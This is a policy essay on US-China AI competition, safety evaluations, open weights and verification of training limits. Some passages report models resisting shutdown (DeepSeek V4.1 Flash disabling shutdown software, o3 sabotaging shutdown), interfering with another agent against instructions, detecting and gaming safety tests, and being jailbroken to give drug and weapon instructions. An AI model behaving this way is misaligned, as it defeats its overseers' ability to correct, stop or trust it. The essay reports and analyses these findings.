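The design favoured the American models. CAISI ran them with the extra filters their developers add for the public, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. That is a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it may understate the protection that Zhipu's own customers get. CAISI also has a political stake in the comparison. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement on the website of NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of, that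 "American AI dominates".

Another test is harder to dismiss as American propaganda because Britain helped run it. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' extra filters to measure their full ability, so the results compare what the models can do, not how readily they refuse.

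Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, monitors Chinese and foreign models with the same tests. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers 15 developers in late 2025, reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on safeguards. Concordia works with Chinese companies and has little reason to flatter American ones, which makes this finding more credible. It also tests honesty, because a dishonest model might misreport its own actions. Only four models scored above 80 on honesty, and 30% scored below 50. In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating.

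DeepSeek then paid Concordia to assess its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no veto over the findings, and the fee didn't depend on them. A tester that wants more contracts still has a reason to be lenient. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig kontroll* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, reports that Concordia found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of leading models in all five areas it tested. A weak model with poor safeguards could get the same result.

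The most direct evidence on loss of control comes from Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, which ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without funding or special access from the company. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, reports that when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. In another task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

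Fangcun's published results include no American model, but Palisade Research, an American group, ran a similar experiment in 2025. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. This shows that Chinese models aren't the only ones that resist shutdown, but the results can't be used to compare the two countries' models, because the set-ups differ and o3 is now old.

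Good behaviour in these tests is also becoming weaker evidence in both China and the US, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory that studies this, found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do so (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). Fangcun noticed the same problem with V4.1 Flash.

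### What developers publish about safety

The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group that organised the 2023 call for a pause, asks reviewers to grade companies' safety practices. The July edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives these grades, in which "existential safety" concerns preparation for extreme risks such as loss of control:

| Company | Country | Overall | Existential safety |
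|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | F |
| Zhipu | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba | China | D− | F |
| xAI | US | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

The leading American companies score higher than the Chinese ones, but xAI scores lower than Zhipu or Alibaba. Reviewers depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company gets a poor grade. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers also praised practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as incident reporting.

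Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. Companies may have run tests privately, and the total probably includes many minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. The article gives no American figure for comparison.

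In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia released a framework for responding to dangerous results. Developers are to strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a "yellow line" and halt its development or release if it crosses a "red line". The framework covers deception and self-copying, but it doesn't bind companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

On this evidence, the most careful developers are American, though some other American companies are not careful. The best-known real incidents, at OpenAI and Anthropic, also involved American models, perhaps because American companies have the most capable agents and report more of what goes wrong. Denying chips to China would slow some of the less careful developers, but it would not reduce the risk from xAI or from accidents at the leading companies.

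### The safety risks of open weights

Open weights make Chinese models harder to control, though easier to inspect. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, filter them and ban users. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says developers can't apply these measures everywhere once the weights are public. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but CAISI notes that users can undo that training. Hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

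Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group often critical of Beijing, used a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked to get DeepSeek and Qwen chatbots to give instructions for making drugs and weapons. His tests were informal, and the models are now old. He argues more broadly that Beijing treats open models as a national strategy and will put that strategy ahead of safety when the two conflict.

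Zhipu's next release partly contradicts him. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia called it the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who still warned that open models with such hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Two weeks is enough to find some problems but not to fix a serious one, and Zhipu can't take the weights back after releasing them.

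Chip controls could reduce this risk by keeping open models further behind the best closed models. If open models trail by nine months instead of four, companies have five more months to find and repair the software flaws that those models will be able to exploit. The same delay would apply to a self-spreading AI that somebody built from downloaded weights.

If exclusion instead led Beijing to restrict exports of model weights, foreign criminals would get fewer new models, but foreign safety researchers would also have fewer to study. CAISI, for example, could not test the next GLM without Zhipu's cooperation.

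### What nuclear operators did after Chernobyl

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unexpectedly frank account of the accident. In September, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In 1989, nuclear operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants and share confidential reports of accidents and near misses.

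The United States and its allies kept their CoCom restrictions on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc while exchanging safety information with it, which counts against the Global Times's claim. On this precedent, Washington could refuse to sell China chips and still tell Beijing when an American AI escaped its operators' control.

Safety warnings can also fail to reach people within the same country, as happened before Chernobyl. In 1983, engineers at Ignalina, a Soviet plant in Lithuania, found that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl had the same type of reactor, but the operators on duty the night of the accident didn't know about the flaw. Rival AI companies in one country could likewise fail to warn each other.

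The comparison is weaker where competition matters. A Soviet power station didn't take customers from an American one, so its operators lost little by admitting a mistake. DeepSeek and OpenAI compete, and either could lose business by reporting an accident honestly. Reactor operators could also discuss valves and emergency procedures without helping anyone build a better bomb. AI safety research is harder to separate from capability, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, including for military purposes.

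Radiation also revealed the accident at Chernobyl to other countries within two days. If a laboratory lost and then regained control of an AI inside its own data centre, outsiders might never find out. An exchange of AI accident reports would therefore depend much more on companies and governments disclosing accidents voluntarily, or on inspectors with the right to look for them.

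## Whether a slowdown can work without China

American companies can slow down without Chinese consent until Chinese developers catch up. How soon that happens depends on the size of the American lead and how fast each side advances. The Global Times commentary ends by claiming that controlling the pace of AI loses its meaning if Washington shuts China out, which is true only of a long slowdown.

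### What a 12-month lead buys

Suppose Chinese developers, at their present speed, would need 12 months to match today's best American models. If American developers stop completely, the Chinese catch up in 12 months, or in 24 months if chip controls halve Chinese speed from the first day.

Amodei wants companies to slow down rather than stop. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *s* and *f* be the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of normal. Chinese developers draw level after *L* / (*f* − *s*) months, provided they are the faster side. By then the slowdown has delayed American AI by

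*L* (1 − *s*) / (*f* − *s*) months.

| American speed | China at full speed | China at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | Level after 12 months, with 12 months of delay | Level after 24 months, with 24 months of delay |
| Quarter speed | Level after 16 months, with 12 months of delay | Level after 48 months, with 36 months of delay |
| Half speed | Level after 24 months, with 12 months of delay | Never level, and the delay keeps growing |

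If Chinese developers keep their speed, a 12-month American lead allows 12 months of delay before China catches up, whether US developers stop for one year or work at half speed for two. If chip controls halve Chinese speed, a partial slowdown allows more total delay than a complete stop, and US developers could work at half speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead. This is the best argument for combining a slowdown with chip controls.

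Epoch AI estimates that the American lead this year is only four months, though, so a complete stop could last four months, or eight if controls halved the pace of Chinese development. Chinese developers' reliance on distillation might extend that a little. But controls take time to work, because Chinese companies already own many chips and have models in progress. If the controls needed a year to take effect, American companies that stopped today would lose even a 12-month lead just as the controls began to help.

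### Slowing down within the lead

If American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows, China has good reason to keep going, because each month of American restraint narrows the gap without China giving anything up. China might slow down anyway if it feared the same dangers, but the plan offers it no reward for doing so. Beijing might also doubt that the slowdown is real, since from outside, a company holding back a finished model looks the same as one that hasn't finished it.

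On current estimates, such a slowdown could last between four and nine months. That is less than Amodei wants, but outside evaluators would have time to examine a model properly, and a company could fix some of what they found. Once the lead is gone, American companies must either speed up again or fall behind. AI would be more capable by then and a rival would be level with them, which may make it a bad time to face that choice, according to race models.

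### Widening the lead before negotiating

A second plan is to use controls to hold China back first and negotiate from a stronger position later. China would then have reason to stockpile foreign chips, build its own and perhaps retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It would also have reason to negotiate early, but only if an agreement would end the controls. If the controls stayed, signing would mean accepting second place in return for a lower risk of a shared disaster.

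This plan also has a timing problem. To widen the lead, American companies have to keep advancing faster than Chinese ones. If controls immediately halved Chinese speed while American companies continued at full speed, the lead would grow by half a month every month and take 16 months to go from four months to 12. American companies could then stop completely for two years before Chinese ones caught up. But Amodei warned in September that a dangerous swarm of AI agents might be only 6 to 12 months away, so by his own estimate the most dangerous period could come before the slowdown began.

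He would probably avoid this by slowing down immediately, while the controls took effect. If both sides moved at half speed, the lead would stay at four months and the slowdown could continue, but Washington would never reach the stronger position from which it was supposed to negotiate.

### Negotiating first

If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, the American lead would no longer limit how long the slowdown could last. The slowdown would last until one side left the agreement or cheated without the other noticing.

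China's interest in a slowdown deal depends on timing. A developer only a few months behind loses little by stopping, especially if the deal also brings it chips. But if Beijing expects to catch up soon, it may prefer to wait and sign as an equal. Washington, by contrast, is less interested in a freeze the shorter its lead is.

A US lead is still useful as insurance in a joint slowdown. If both countries stop, China secretly resumes at full speed, and the United States finds out three months later, a 12-month lead shrinks to nine months and a four-month lead to one. A long lead therefore lets Washington tolerate slow or imperfect inspections, so even people who want to negotiate first have a reason to keep some controls until a deal is in force.

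China has no lead to protect it against cheating. If American companies cheated for three months, China would fall three months further behind. It would therefore need better inspections than the Americans would, but it currently sees less of their work than they see of China's.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

So far the US and Chinese governments have talked about AI while Washington has tightened its controls, and no agreement requires anyone to slow down. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. Former American officials told him the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Washington a good reason to attend and Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says.

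The consultant Paul Triolo had modest expectations for the US-China AI talks. He thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

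During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, which appear together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The two militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. But the Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

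This was a little more than some observers had expected. A week before the summit, Palmer (2026) wrote in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* that productive alignment on AI safety was unlikely. He argued that America's technology elite worries about superintelligence, while Chinese officials think more about technical failures and effects such as youth unemployment. The two countries don't need to settle that difference to have an incident channel, but they would need to for a joint slowdown, because governments with different fears will want to slow down different things.

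On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next talks should also cover how to test advanced models before their release. He described the incident channel as a way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold matters because a government could reasonably have decided that the attack on Hugging Face, which did very little damage, wasn't serious enough to report, even though other developers needed that kind of warning.

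Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Bessent as saying afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI on the same day.

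Neither government appears to have published an account of the separate AI dialogue that both had promised for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Amodei's second essay says about China

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is mainly about American law. He proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development as a whole. The proposal for embedded evaluators has progressed the most. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he writes that a White House accord on "super intelligence" recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

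Amodei keeps his September position that the United States should seek coordination with China while maintaining export controls. He also rules out a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. These commitments could conflict. If nobody could build AI safely, Anthropic's decision to stop would not protect anyone from a Chinese project that continued, and Amodei would need an agreement with Beijing far more than he does now.

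The second essay doesn't seem to have provoked a comparable response in China to the first. One likely reason is that most of its proposals would restrict American companies, which gives Chinese critics less to attack. Beijing was also busy with new American measures. On 16 November the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning answered a question about an AI supply-chain agreement that Washington had signed with nine countries. She said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. She repeated the complaint about exclusion but not the Global Times's claim that exclusion makes AI more dangerous.

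### Whether restrictions destroy the trust a deal needs

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, raised this worry in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He thinks it unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. But he accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, so his objection is mainly to the language. Washington could keep the controls but talk instead about what both countries stand to lose.

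Falcucci also worries about Western voters. He cites a study that found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. He doesn't name the study or give the size of the effect, so his letter is weak evidence. He also acknowledges that the study concerned the public, not the leaders who make decisions. Public opinion would probably matter more for a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the US Senate, than for an incident channel that a president can set up alone.

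In survey experiments published in 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek also found that people in the United States and China were prone to see the other country's defensive moves as threats. Asking them to consider the other country's point of view didn't reliably help, and sometimes backfired.

The usual reply is that a state bargains only when it has something to gain or lose. If Washington gave up its controls before the talks, it would have less to offer. Chinese commentators reason the same way about the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead in AI.

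The history of nuclear arms control supports both views. In November 1983 the United States began placing new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks on such weapons. The two governments resumed negotiations in March 1985 and signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished the whole class of missile. The American missiles gave Moscow a reason to make a deal, though a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also helped. But the talks stopped for about 16 months, four times as long as the current American lead in AI.

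American restrictions have not had that effect so far this year. The September agreement came less than three weeks after three American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The November rule on rented chips, which is close to one that Stan reports Amodei had requested, took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite unresolved disputes over chips. Analysts still expected the new curbs to test the relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

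Beijing sometimes breaks off safety talks in protest. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It hasn't broken off AI talks over chip controls, but the agreements of 2026 required little of either country. A limit on training would require a great deal of both, and distrust could easily prevent one even if it doesn't prevent a hotline.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

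A promise to be careful is almost impossible to check. A promise not to train any model with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations is easier, because a very large training run needs many chips for weeks or months. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, set out a way to check such a limit in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it doesn't reveal them.
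2. The developer gives inspectors a record of its training runs. They repeat small parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints.
3. Inspectors track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, so that nobody can assemble a large number in secret.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in that run.

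The largest runs would be hard to hide even without fingerprints. To train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in 90 days, a developer would need about 160,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 225 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity records could reveal such a site. A model on the scale of Kimi K2 Thinking would need only about 1,350 chips and 2 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply, though Kimi is almost as capable as Grok. As methods improve, inspectors would have to lower the limit and look inside many more buildings.

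Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to check. AI agents that design experiments use the same chips as agents that write accounting software, so inspectors would need to know what the agents were doing as well as where the chips were. Evaluators working inside the companies could find out, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic accepting one from China or DeepSeek accepting one from the United States.

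The 1987 missile treaty offers a less intrusive model. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They checked what left the factories without learning how the other side designed its missiles. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way.

Both governments would also have trouble enforcing an agreement at home. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to lower the pollution readings, and local officials might similarly cheat to protect a successful AI company. The US government faces lawsuits, lobbying and a divided Congress. Palmer warns that Chinese leaders, who can change regulations almost at will, might see an American failure to deliver as dishonesty.

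### Where the chips would come from

Because so few companies make advanced chips, sales records from Nvidia and TSMC would give inspectors a list of most of the chips they had to find.

Export controls make that list more useful but less complete. They keep China's total computing power small, so the amount that inspectors miss is small too. But they also encourage smuggling, which removes chips from the record, and they push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, which foreigners can't count without Beijing's permission. The longer the controls last, the more of China's computing power will be missing from American suppliers' records.

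A deal could instead offer China chips in return for accepting inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Washington could license a fixed number of chips that report their location and save fingerprints, and stop deliveries if China broke the limit. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place, which leaves little room for such an offer.

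The promise of more American chips may not be enough to make Beijing accept inspectors. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had either, but a verification scheme would probably require at least tracking. China has also ordered few of the better H200s. In November Bessent attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. Beijing may prefer to wait for Huawei rather than buy from Nvidia now.
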